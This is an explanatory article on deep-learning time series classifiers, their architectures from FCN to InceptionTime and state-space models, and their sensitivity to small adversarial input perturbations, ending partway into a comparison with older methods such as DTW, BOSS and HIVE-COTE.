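# Deep learning for time series classification and its sensitivity to small input perturbations

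## What time series classifiers do and what counts as a small change

Time series classification (TSC) is the task of assigning one of several labels to an ordered sequence of measurements. Ismail Fawaz (2020), in *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, gives the example of a program that learns from labelled electrocardiograms, some from healthy patients and some from patients with heart disease, to predict whether a new one shows a pathology. Deep neural networks, which learn useful features directly from the measurements, are among the most accurate tools for the task. However, a change to the measurements too small for a person to notice can make a network switch from the right label to a wrong one.

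In Coffee, a small public dataset, each series is a spectrograph of a coffee sample, labelled by the kind of bean, Robusta or Arabica. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) describes a deep network trained on this dataset that labelled every test series correctly. When the researchers altered each test series slightly, in a direction they computed from the network itself, accuracy fell to 50%. In one example, the network correctly labelled a spectrograph as Robusta, but labelled it Arabica after the alteration. Arabica is the more expensive bean, so a dishonest seller could use such an alteration to pass off Robusta as Arabica.

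### Series, labels and the UCR archive

A series of length $T$ is an ordered list of real numbers, $X = [x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T]$. In the Coffee dataset, $T$ is 286. Its values are ordered along a spectrum, not by time, but the classifier still treats them as a time series, in which the order carries information and neighbouring values tend to be related.

A time series is single-channel if it has one measurement per time point and multi-channel if it has several. A series with $d$ channels and $T$ time points is a $d \times T$ table of numbers. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-channel case at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Two monitors record beam losses while a bent crystal rotates inside the Large Hadron Collider. A network takes both recordings as input and assigns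 one of three labels: "channeling" (the crystal is steering stray particles into an absorber, as it should), "no channeling", or "partial well" (a shallower trapping effect that the operators do not want).

Developers fit a classifier to a training set of labelled series and then measure its accuracy on a separate test set. *TimePoint* (2025) lists 28 series in each set for the Coffee dataset. Each test series therefore accounts for about 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, and the fall from 100% to 50% means that the classifier got 14 series wrong.

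Coffee belongs to the UCR archive, the standard public collection of single-channel datasets. Eamonn Keogh's group at the University of California, Riverside, released it in 2002 with 16 datasets. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) trace its growth to 45 datasets, then 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018, in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, and have expanded the main multi-channel collection from 30 problems to 133. Every UCR dataset has a fixed split into training and test series, so if two laboratories report different accuracies for the same method, the split is not the cause.

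The archive is simpler than most real applications. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) concede in *The UCR Time Series Archive* that every series in it belongs to exactly one class, so a classifier never has to answer "unknown". They give the example of the cricket datasets, where each recording shows one of twelve umpire hand signals, although a real umpire makes no signal for perhaps 99% of a match. A high score on the archive is therefore evidence that a classifier can sort clean, pre-cut examples, but a deployed system usually has to do more.

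### Normalising a series

Many pipelines rescale a series before classifying it. Z-normalisation subtracts the series' mean $\mu$ from every value and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that the result has mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

$$N(X) = \frac{X - \mu(X)}{\sigma(X)}.$$

Z-normalization subtracts a series' mean and divides by its standard deviation, which removes offset and scale but keeps the shape. For example, the series 1, 3, 1, 3 has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the series 10, 30, 10, 30 has mean 20 and standard deviation 10, so both become −1, 1, −1, 1. Dau and colleagues defend this step with GunPoint, a dataset that tracks the hand of an actor who is either drawing a gun or only pointing. A classifier could gain a little accuracy from the absolute height of the hand, but it would then fail the following week if the camera had zoomed in or an actor had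 put on higher heels.

Normalisation also sets the units for small changes. A change of 0.1 to a normalised value is a tenth of that series' standard deviation, which is 0.1 raw units in the first series above and 1 raw unit in the second. Dau and colleagues supplied the datasets they added in 2018 without normalisation where they could, so a change of 0.1 in those datasets may be in raw units. Anyone who applies a change of 0.1 across all 128 datasets should first check the units in each.

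### From scores to a label

The last layer of a classification network produces one number per label, its score or logit. The label with the highest score wins. Suppose a network gives a coffee spectrograph a score of 2.0 for Robusta and 1.0 for Arabica (these numbers, and those that follow from them, are invented for illustration). The softmax function turns scores $z_k$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

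$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Here it gives 0.73 for Robusta and 0.27 for Arabica. People read these as probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the network is right.

The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest, here 1.0. If a change to the spectrograph shrinks the margin to zero, the two labels tie, and any further change in the same direction makes the label Arabica. The inputs at which the preferred label changes form the decision boundary. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues mapped the network's internal features for the Coffee test series onto a plane, and the altered series had moved towards the boundary between the two classes.

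An input with a large margin can still be close to the boundary if the scores change quickly as the input changes. The gradient measures how quickly they change. Defining it requires a loss, a number that is small when the network puts high probability on the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. For the Robusta sample, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the probability were 0.99, the loss would be about 0.01.

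The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has $T$ entries, one for each point of the series. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the value at that point increases. If the entry for point 40 is 0.02, raising $x_{40}$ by 0.1 adds roughly 0.002 to the loss. If the entry is −0.02, lowering $x_{40}$ by 0.1 does the same. During training, developers use the gradient with respect to the network's weights to reduce the loss. A person looking for a harmful change to the input keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to increase the loss.

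### How large is a small change?

Write the change as $\delta = [\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T]$, so that the altered series is $X + \delta$. Two measures of its size appear throughout the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_t |\delta_t|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_T^2}.$$

L∞ measures the largest change at any single point, and L2 measures the Euclidean length of the whole change. Each series in FordA, a UCR dataset on engine faults, has 500 noise measurements. A change of 0.1 at every point has an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of $0.1 \times \sqrt{500}$, about 2.24. A change of 0.5 at only 20 points has the same L2 size but an L∞ size of 0.5, and a spike of 2.24 at a single point has a size of 2.24 on both measures. An L2 limit of 2.24 therefore allows both a small change along the whole series and a large spike at one point, while an L∞ limit of 0.1 allows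 only the small change.

The perturbation set contains every change that a test allows, and the budget ε is the largest size allowed under the stated measure. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, defines the set with the L2 norm as $S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\}$, but his experiments limit the change in each value to ±0.1, which is an L∞ limit. A budget means little without its measure. On a FordA series, which has 500 points, a change of 0.1 at every point has an L∞ size of 0.1 but an L2 size of about 2.24, more than 22 times as large.

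There is less agreement on how to choose ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, base the choice on the precision of the instrument. An ordinary digital image discards everything below 1/255 of its brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to a smaller difference. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues set ε to 0.1 heuristically, in line with earlier work on images, so the value is unrelated to the spectrometer that produced the Coffee data. The CERN budgets have a firmer basis because Fink and colleagues chose them after examining the noise in normal recordings. They allowed 0.10 standard deviations for fluctuations common to both channels, plus 0.02 for each channel separately.

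### Noise, worst cases and tampering

Ordinary sensor noise does not depend on the classifier. At CERN it includes readout and digitisation noise, which averages close to zero, and beam fluctuations, which disturb both monitors at once. Mild noise of this kind usually reduces a classifier's accuracy, but not by much. *Breaking feature collapse in self-supervised time series encoders* (2026) reports an experiment with random noise at 5% of each channel's standard deviation and a pretrained network that had only five labelled examples per class. Accuracy fell by 3.18 percentage points when the classifier used the network's single summary vector, and by 1.10 points when it used an average over segments of the series.

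An adversarial perturbation is a small change, found by search, that makes the classifier change its label. Researchers first reported such changes for image networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues followed with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step search presented at a conference in 2015. FGSM was later used to produce the 50% result on Coffee. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits the first observation to Szegedy's paper, while *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) cites both that paper and 2013 work by Biggio and colleagues.

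The invented Robusta sample shows why searched changes do more harm than random noise of the same size. Suppose the gradient of the loss has size 0.02 at each of the 286 points, positive at some and negative at others. Moving every value by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss adds 0.002 at each point, or 0.57 in total. The loss rises from 0.31 to about 0.89, the probability of Robusta drops to 0.41, and the label becomes Arabica. Random changes of plus or minus 0.1 raise the loss at some points and lower it at others, so they mostly cancel, and the total is typically only about 0.03. These sums are approximations because real networks are not exactly linear. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar contrast on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Accuracy was 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, but 0% under searched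 changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest examples of people with a motive to tamper deliberately: a seller who passes off Robusta as Arabica, a carmaker who hides excess emissions during a test, and a thief who disguises electricity use. A tamperer may use the same search as a tester, but with different aims and constraints. The coffee seller gains only if Robusta is classified as Arabica. He may have no access to the network's gradients, or no way to alter the recording after the instrument has made it. But he is not bound by a perturbation budget, and can make any change that nobody will notice or check.

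Most time series classifiers probably face no such adversary. The CERN network is one of them, but Fink and colleagues still searched for worst cases because noise that mimics a channeling signal could lead operators to stop a scan at a poor crystal angle. Carlini and colleagues give the statistical reason for searching instead of relying on random trials. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and so can hardly tell the system from one that never fails. A search looks for failures directly, so if a powerful search finds none within the perturbation set, that is strong evidence that random noise within the same set will do no harm either.

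A successful search for a harmful change proves that one exists, but it doesn't show how often such a change occurs naturally. In the digit example, networks that failed on every change found by search still classified half of the heavily noisy images correctly. Someone approving a classifier for a setting without attackers therefore needs the noise test to estimate the expected error rate and the worst-case test to see how much worse performance could be.

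### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test series that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a given attack, with a set limit on how much the attack can change the series. Han tested InceptionTime, a widely used group of convolutional networks, on the UCR archive and found a clean accuracy of 0.823. Robust accuracy ranged from 0.437 to 0.486 under six attacks that could change each value by at most 0.1. It was highest under FGSM, which takes one step, and lowest under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps.

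Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the classifier, and a better search can only lower it. Fink and colleagues ran PGD against the CERN network in two software packages, with the same settings and perturbation set, and got robust accuracies of 0.794 and 0.838. The lower figure is closer to the true robust accuracy, but it is still an upper limit because a gradient search can miss harmful changes.

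Their definition also differs from the usual one in that it counts a test series as robust if the attack fails to change the prediction, even if that prediction was wrong to begin with. Clean accuracy on the 296 test windows was 0.939, so the network mislabelled 18 windows before the attack. A robust accuracy of 0.794 corresponds to 235 unchanged predictions, which may include some or all of those 18. The share of windows that were both correct and unchanged is therefore between 0.733 and 0.794.

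## How deep time series classifiers work, from early networks to InceptionTime

InceptionTime, the classifier that Han attacked, consists almost entirely of convolutions with different weights. Two earlier networks, the fully convolutional network and the ResNet, also use convolutions, but in simpler arrangements.

### Convolution on a short series

A convolution slides a short list of weights, the filter, along a series. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values they line up with and adds the products. Take the series 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 and the filter (−1, 0, 1). Each output is then the next value minus the previous one. With an extra zero at each end, so that the output is as long as the input, the result is

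$$0,\ 0,\ 3,\ 3,\ 0,\ -3,\ -3,\ 0.$$

The output is positive where the series rises, negative where it falls and zero where it is flat. Most networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero and here leaves 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0. Together, the filter and the ReLU detect rises. In a deep network, the weights start at random values and training adjusts them.

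If the bump in the series moves one step later, the output moves one step later but is otherwise the same, so its average after the ReLU is still 0.75. A network that averages over time can therefore detect a rise anywhere in the series with three weights. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every time point, so it has to learn to detect a rise separately at each position.

A layer normally has many filters, and each produces one output series, called a channel. Each filter in the next layer spans all of these channels. A layer with $C_{in}$ input channels, $C_{out}$ output channels and filters of length $k$ therefore has $C_{in} \times C_{out} \times k$ weights, and much of the later design work was meant to keep this number small.

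### The fully convolutional network and the ResNet

*Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) proposed three networks as simple baselines for comparison. The simplest has three fully connected layers of 500 units and doesn't use the order of the measurements, whereas the fully convolutional network (FCN) does. In a comparison of eleven methods on 44 UCR datasets, the FCN had or tied for the lowest error on 18 datasets, compared with 2 for the fully connected network.

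The FCN has three convolutional layers, with 128 filters of length 8, 256 of length 5 and 128 of length 3. After each convolution comes batch normalisation, which rescales every channel using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of training series, and then a ReLU. The number of convolution weights is

$$1\cdot128\cdot8 + 128\cdot256\cdot5 + 256\cdot128\cdot3 = 263{,}168.$$

Offsets and normalisation constants bring the total to 264,704, the figure that Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues (2024), in *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification*, list for the FCN without its final layer. (Ali Ismail-Fawaz, who led that paper, is not the Hassan Ismail Fawaz who led the work on InceptionTime.)

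The third layer outputs 128 channels, each as long as the original series. Global average pooling replaces each channel with its mean over time, leaving 128 numbers regardless of the series' length. The final layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of these numbers and applies softmax. The Coffee dataset has two labels and series of 286 points, so the final layer needs 256 weights. Without the averaging, a fully connected layer would need 73,216 weights, with only 28 training series to fit them. Ismail Fawaz suspects that one competing network did worse than the FCN and the ResNet because it used a fully connected layer instead of averaging.

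Averaging also makes it possible to trace a score back to parts of the series. If $S_k(t)$ is the value of channel $k$ at time $t$, and $w_k^c$ is that channel's weight for label $c$, then

$$M_c(t) = \sum_k w_k^c\, S_k(t)$$

is what time $t$ contributes to the score for label $c$. Wang's team plotted this quantity, the class activation map, for a dataset called CBF. For one of its three labels, the largest contributions came from the place where the series drops sharply.

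The ResNet (residual network) has nine convolutional layers in three blocks. The three layers in each block have filters of length 8, 5 and 3. Each layer has 64 filters in the first block and 128 in the other two. A shortcut adds the block's input $x$ to the output $h_3$ of its third layer, giving $y = h_3 + x$. The gradient can pass directly through this addition to earlier layers, which makes deep networks easier to train.

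Wang and colleagues expected such a deep network to overfit by learning quirks of the small UCR training sets that do not carry over to new series. The ResNet's average rank on their 44 datasets was slightly worse than the FCN's, 4.39 against 3.98. But on a larger set of 85 datasets, Ismail Fawaz found that the ResNet came first on 50 and was significantly more accurate than the FCN.

### Inside InceptionTime

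Each layer of the FCN or the ResNet has a single filter length, so the designer has to guess how long the informative patterns will be. To avoid this guess, *InceptionTime* (Ismail Fawaz, Lucas and colleagues, 2019) uses filters of several lengths side by side. It adapts this arrangement, called the Inception module, from image recognition and makes the filters about ten times longer than in recent image versions. Such long filters are computationally practical because a time series has only one dimension, while an image has two.

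After the first module, each module receives 128 channels and processes them as follows:

1. A bottleneck of 32 filters of length 1 mixes the 128 channels into 32. It works on each time point separately.
2. Three sets of 32 filters, of lengths 10, 20 and 40, slide along those 32 channels in parallel.
3. A fourth branch starts again from the 128 input channels. It replaces each value with the largest value in a small window around it (max pooling), then mixes the result into 32 channels with another 32 filters of length 1.
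4. The module joins the four sets of 32 channels into an output of 128 channels.

Software implementations specify details that the paper omits. The open-source package qumphy applies batch normalisation and a ReLU after the joining step. The documentation for *InceptionTimeClassifier* in aeon, a widely used time series toolkit, gives a pooling window of 3 that moves one step at a time. By default, aeon also adds a set of fixed, hand-designed filters that the 2019 network did not have, so this setting is the first thing to check when comparing new results with published ones.

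The bottleneck makes the long filters cheap. The convolution weights in a later module number

$$\underbrace{128\cdot32}_{\text{bottleneck}} + \underbrace{32\cdot32\cdot(10+20+40)}_{\text{long filters}} + \underbrace{128\cdot32}_{\text{pooling branch}} = 79{,}872.$$

Without the bottleneck, the long filters would span 128 channels instead of 32 and would alone need $128\cdot32\cdot70 = 286{,}720$ weights. The bottleneck cuts the network's total from about 1.47 million weights to 420,192. The *InceptionTime* paper reports a saving of "almost half", but its layer sizes imply a reduction of more than two-thirds.

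Six modules form one network, in two residual blocks of three modules each. Global average pooling and a softmax layer complete it, as in the FCN. InceptionTime itself is an ensemble of five such networks, identical in design but trained from different random starting weights. For each label it averages their probabilities:

$$\hat{y}_c = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} p_c(X;\theta_j),$$

where $\theta_j$ stands for the weights of network $j$. If the five networks gave Robusta probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.40, the average would be 0.65 and the label Robusta, although two of the five preferred Arabica. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues chose an ensemble because the accuracy of a single network varied widely from one training run to the next.

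### How much of the series each network uses at once

The receptive field is the number of input points that can influence one value in the last convolutional layer. For filters of lengths $k_1, \dots, k_d$ that move one step at a time, it is

$$1 + \sum_{i=1}^{d}(k_i - 1).$$

In the FCN, a first-layer value depends on 8 input points. A second-layer value combines five neighbouring first-layer values, so it depends on 12 points, and a third-layer value depends on 14. The ResNet repeats the FCN's three filter lengths three times, so its receptive field is $1 + 3\cdot(7+4+2) = 40$ points. The Inception network's receptive field, along the path through its longest filters, is $1 + 6\cdot39 = 235$ points. On a Coffee series of 286 points, the ResNet's receptive field covers 14% of the series and the Inception network's covers 82%.

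Global average pooling then averages across all the windows, which discards their order. If two events lie 300 points apart in the middle of a long recording, any of these networks can detect that both occurred, but not which came first.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues trained the networks on all 128 UCR datasets. The table combines their accuracies and weight counts with the receptive fields worked out above.

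| Network | Receptive field (points) | Weights before the final layer | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 14 | 264,704 | 0.788 |
| ResNet | 40 | 504,000 | 0.807 |
| Inception, one network | 235 | 420,192 | 0.839 |
| InceptionTime, five networks | 235 | about 2.1 million | 0.849 |

A single Inception network has fewer weights than the ResNet but scores 3.3 percentage points higher, and the ensemble adds one more point. Ensembling alone does not explain InceptionTime's lead. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compared it with an ensemble of five ResNets on 85 datasets, and it won on 54, tied on 8 and lost on 23.

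### What max pooling can ignore

According to *InceptionTime*, the max-pooling branch is meant to make the model "invariant to small perturbations". The paper does not specify which perturbations, and it reports no experiments without the branch.

Max pooling is insensitive to small shifts in time and to small changes in values below the local maximum, but not to changes in the height of a peak. For example, if a pooling window contains the values 2, 5, 1, the output is 5. It stays 5 if the peak moves elsewhere in the window or if the 2 rises to 2.1. But if the peak rises to 5.1, so does the output. Because the windows overlap, the outputs on either side also rise, unless their windows contain a larger value.

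The pooling branch's tolerance to small shifts adds little, because global average pooling already handles much larger ones, as the bump example showed. Its lack of tolerance to changes in height matters more, because an attack such as FGSM changes every value in the series. Those changes also reach the next module through the three convolution branches, which have no pooling. Han's results provide no evidence that the pooling branch protects the network against changes found by search.

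In *LiteInception*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the max-pooling branch in a network for diagnosing faults in light aircraft. They argue that taking the maximum picks out temperature spikes and threshold crossings that a weighted sum could blur. If so, the branch makes the network more responsive to spikes, including false ones, which is close to the opposite of invariance.

### Which parts of the design matter

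Ismail Fawaz and colleagues varied the parts of InceptionTime one at a time, on the 85 datasets of the 2015 UCR archive and on synthetic series. Each synthetic series was weak noise with one strong pattern a tenth as long as the series, and the pattern's position determined the label. Deeper networks and longer filters did better as the series grew longer, and the researchers concluded that longer patterns need larger receptive fields.

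The design of the synthetic task allows another explanation. Averaging over time discards the pattern's position, so the network can recover it only from windows that contain both the pattern and an end of the series, where the added zeros begin. With a larger receptive field, more windows contain both. The experiment may therefore exaggerate the value of long windows for tasks where position does not matter.

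The UCR results were less clear-cut. Networks with one or three modules, which have receptive fields of 40 and 118 points respectively, were significantly less accurate than the standard network with six. Networks with more than six modules were slightly but not significantly less accurate, a drop the researchers attribute to overfitting. Filters longer than the default also reduced accuracy slightly.

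The best filter length also did not grow steadily with the length of the series. The researchers compared the default with two versions whose longest filters had 8 and 64 points. The 64-point version ranked best on series of 251 to 450 points. On series of 701 to 1,000 points, it ranked worst and the 8-point version ranked best. The default ranked best on series above 1,000 points. Each of these groups has only about 15 datasets, so a designer should test filter lengths on the data at hand.

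Removing the bottleneck made no significant difference to accuracy, so its benefit is that it reduces the number of weights. Removing the shortcuts made no significant difference overall either, but the network then overfitted badly on one synthetic dataset, ShapeletSim. Halving the number of filters did no significant harm, while using more than 32 per set made accuracy significantly worse. Increasing the ensemble beyond five networks, to 10, 20 or 30, brought no significant gain.

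They chose these settings from results on the archive's test series and acknowledge that this can fit a design to the benchmark. As a check, they built a version with the second-best value of every setting: nine modules, 16 filters per set, a longest filter of 32, a bottleneck of 64 and a batch size of 32. Its average rank was only slightly lower, and the difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.71).

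That check does not address problems in the archive itself. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced all 128 datasets to their origins and judged that the labels in 52 of them do not pose a real prediction problem. For example, PigAirwayPressure comes from a study of whether airway pressure can reveal bleeding, but the archive's task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced the trace. In 41 datasets the test set is not independent of the training set, and in PowerCons 37% of the test series are exact copies of training series.

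They also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who rearranged the time points of every series in the same random order. Accuracy hardly changed on roughly a third of 112 datasets. Such datasets provide little evidence about the best filter length, because a classifier can do well on them without using any local pattern.

### Lighter versions

Later designers have shown that most of the weights in an Inception network are dispensable. LITE, the network that Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose, has 9,814 weights, 2.34% of the Inception total. Most of the saving comes from splitting each convolution into two steps. The first applies one filter to each channel separately. The second mixes the channels at each time point with filters of length 1. The weight count falls from $C_{in} \times C_{out} \times k$ to

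$$C_{in} \times k + C_{in} \times C_{out}.$$

With 32 channels in, 32 out and filters of length 40, that is 2,304 weights instead of 40,960.

LITE has only three convolutional layers but compensates with the filters it uses in them. The first layer runs filters of three lengths in parallel, alongside fixed filters that detect rises, falls and peaks. The second and third layers use dilation, which leaves gaps between the points a filter reads. With a dilation of 2, a filter of length 3 reads every other point, so its three weights span five points. An ensemble of five LITE networks reached a mean accuracy of 84.62% on the 128 datasets, compared with 84.91% for InceptionTime, and the difference was not significant.

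A single LITE network trailed a single Inception network by more than ten points on four datasets. The researchers attribute this to long series and small training sets. However, Swelam and colleagues class one of the four, PigAirwayPressure, as a task the archive made up and another, ShapeletSim, as a toy problem built to suit one family of methods. The losses on those two may matter little to someone with a real monitoring task.

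H-InceptionTime, a larger network, also uses the fixed filters, placing them beside the first Inception module. *Bake off redux* (2023), a broad comparison of classifiers, describes the resulting gain over InceptionTime on 112 datasets as small but significant.

Wei and colleagues removed whole branches instead. Each of their modules keeps one set of filters, of length 3, and the max-pooling branch. The network has 70% fewer weights than their InceptionTime baseline and runs more than eight times faster on an ordinary processor, but loses up to 3% in performance. However, they describe the original filter lengths as 3, 5 and 7 rather than 10, 20 and 40, so their baseline had far shorter filters than the published network.

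Their explanation for the small loss is also doubtful. They expect fault signatures to last from tens of time steps to over a hundred and claim that six layers of length-3 filters can cover that range, but they calculate a receptive field of 13 steps. If the network works well on their flight records of 2,048 steps, it probably relies on short fragments and on averages over the whole flight, not on complete signatures.

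### Networks that reach across the whole series

A transformer removes the limit on the receptive field. Its central operation, self-attention, computes the new value at each time point as a weighted average over all time points, weighting each one by how well its features match those of the point being updated. Since attention alone ignores order, the network also needs a code for each position. ConvTran, which Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues call the reference deep model for multi-channel series, extracts local features with convolutions, then applies attention with position codes.

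The drawback of comparing every point with every other is that the computation grows with the square of the series' length. A series of 500 points takes 250,000 comparisons, but one of 17,984 points, the longest in the older multi-channel archive, takes over 320 million. *FAIM* (2025) gives this as a reason to use Mamba, a type of state-space model whose computation grows only in proportion to length.

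A state-space model reads the series in order and keeps a running summary, the state $s_t$. At each step it updates the state with the new input $u_t$ and computes an output $y_t$ from the result:

$$s_t = \bar{A}\,s_{t-1} + \bar{B}\,u_t, \qquad y_t = C\,s_t + D\,u_t.$$

The step size $\Delta$ sets how fast old information fades. In the simplest case, where the state is a single number, the update can take the form

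$$s_t = e^{-\Delta}s_{t-1} + (1-e^{-\Delta})u_t.$$

Ten steps later, an input has 37% of its original effect on the state if $\Delta = 0.1$, but less than 0.01% if $\Delta = 1$. In Mamba, $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the current input, so the network can keep its state when the signal is quiet and update it quickly when an event occurs.

Jung and Kim (2026), in *MambaSL*, adapted a single Mamba layer to classification with four changes:

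- They lengthened the filters that prepare the input to 2% of the series, with a minimum of three points.
- They made it optional whether $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ vary with the input, because many series follow much the same dynamics throughout. Fixed values often worked better.
- They removed the shortcut $D\,u_t$, which forces all information through the state. They cite the InceptionTime shortcut experiment in support.
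- They replaced the plain average over time with a learned one.

For the learned average, the network computes a set of label scores $l_t$ and an importance value $g_t$ at each time step. The final scores are

$$l = \sum_t \alpha_t\, l_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{g_t}}{\sum_i e^{g_i}}.$$

If all the importance values are equal, the weighted average is the same as an ordinary average. If one moment has a much larger value than the rest, it largely determines the label, which suits a recording whose class can be identified from one brief event. A disturbance at that moment then affects the label far more than it would under an ordinary average.

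MambaSL's average accuracy across 30 multi-channel datasets was 1.41 percentage points higher than the next-best method's. Jung and Kim searched about 200 combinations of settings for each model and kept the best one for each dataset. Tuning alone raised the accuracy of models designed for forecasting by 3.04 points on average, more than twice MambaSL's lead. Training any of these networks once with default settings will therefore probably give lower accuracy, and perhaps a different ranking.

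Series length can matter much more than that. In *A Simple State Space Model Excels at Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2026), the best state-space model mislabelled 13.9% of the test series in EigenWorms, a set of worm-movement recordings with 17,984 points each. ConvTran mislabelled 34.6% and the hybrid Inception network 59.4%. On Epilepsy, where each series has only 206 points and fits inside an Inception network's receptive field, the hybrid network mislabelled 2.8% and the state-space model 6.1%.

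### Pretrained encoders

All the networks above start from random weights and learn only from the user's labelled series. A pretrained encoder has already learned from a large collection of other series, usually without labels, and turns each new series into a vector of features. The user then fits a small classifier to those vectors.

*Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* (2026) compares two such encoders. The version of MOMENT it uses has 125 million weights and was trained to fill in hidden parts of series. Mantis has 8 million weights and was trained contrastively, which typically teaches an encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same series and different vectors to different series. The developers' choice of alterations therefore helps determine which changes the encoder learns to ignore.

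The classifier on top can be very simple. *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* includes one that assigns each series to the class with the nearest average vector, and *Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification* (2026) uses logistic regression on all 128 UCR datasets. In both cases, nearly all the weights are in the shared encoder. If its developers have published those weights, as MOMENT's have, an attacker can compute gradients through most of the classifier without accessing the deployed system.

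## Choosing between a deep network and older methods

Until InceptionTime appeared in 2019, the most accurate time series classifiers were not neural networks. Most of the older methods compare series with one another, or turn each series into a row of distances or pattern counts and pass the rows to a general-purpose classifier. Few fit a statistical model of how the measurements arose, although people sometimes call them "conventional statistical methods". Several of the older methods have improved a good deal since 2019, so a comparison from that year is no longer enough to choose between them and a deep network.

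### Comparing whole series

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new series the label of the closest training series. Adding up the differences point by point measures closeness poorly when the same event comes slightly earlier in one recording than in another. Suppose the new series A is 0, 0, 3, 0, and the training set contains B (0, 2, 0, 0), which has a similar peak one step earlier, and C, which is flat at zero. The squared differences add up to 13 between A and B but only 9 between A and C, so A gets C's label.

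Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows one point to pair with several neighbouring points in the other series, as long as the pairs stay in order. It finds the cheapest such alignment by filling in a table, where $D(i,j)$ is the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ points of A with the first $j$ points of B:

$$D(i,j) = (a_i - b_j)^2 + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

| | B: 0 | B: 2 | B: 0 | B: 0 |
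|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A: 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A: 3 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| A: 0 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom-right cell gives a distance of 1. A's first two zeros pair with B's first zero, the 3 pairs with the 2, and A's last zero pairs with B's last two, so only the difference in height between the peaks adds to the distance. The distance from A to the flat series is still 9, because the 3 has to pair with a zero. B is now closer, so A gets B's label.

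A nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW needs little or no training, but each comparison between two series of length $T$ fills a matrix of $T^2$ cells. Labelling one Coffee series means comparing it with 28 training series of 286 points, which fills about 2.3 million cells. DTW also discounts shifts in time, which is a drawback when the classes differ in timing. According to *Bake off redux*, researchers regarded the classifier as the state of the art until a large comparison published in 2017. Its mean accuracy on 112 UCR datasets is 75.6%, compared with 83.7% for Proximity Forest, which builds decision trees from eleven elastic distances like DTW.

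### Looking for short patterns

A shapelet is a short segment of a training series that helps to distinguish the classes. The method slides the shapelet along a new series, measures its distance to the window at each position after z-normalising both, and keeps the smallest distance. For example, if the shapelet is one abnormal heartbeat, any recording that contains a similar beat would have a small distance, wherever the beat occurs. An ordinary classifier then uses the distances to many shapelets as features.

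That smallest distance is much the same whether a recording contains one abnormal beat or twenty. Dictionary methods count patterns instead. BOSS, a well-known example, processes each window of a series in four steps:

1. It rescales the window to a standard deviation of 1.
2. It breaks the window into waves of different frequencies (a Fourier transform) and keeps only the slowest few.
3. It replaces each remaining coefficient with a letter for the range it falls in, so that the window becomes a word such as DAAC.
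4. It adds one to the count for that word.

BOSS turns the series into a histogram of word counts and gives it the label of the most similar histogram in the training set. The histogram leaves out the rapid waves and the exact coefficients. This is meant to remove noise, but it does not show how the method responds to changes found by search. The histogram also leaves out the order of the words, though some later dictionary methods recover part of it by keeping separate counts for different sections of the series.

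### HIVE-COTE and the 2019 comparison

No single kind of feature suits every problem, so HIVE-COTE trains several kinds of classifier and combines their probabilities. The version compared with InceptionTime had 37 classifiers, grouped into modules based on flexible distances, shapelets, word counts, statistics over fixed intervals and frequency spectra. Modules that do better in cross-validation on the training data get more weight.

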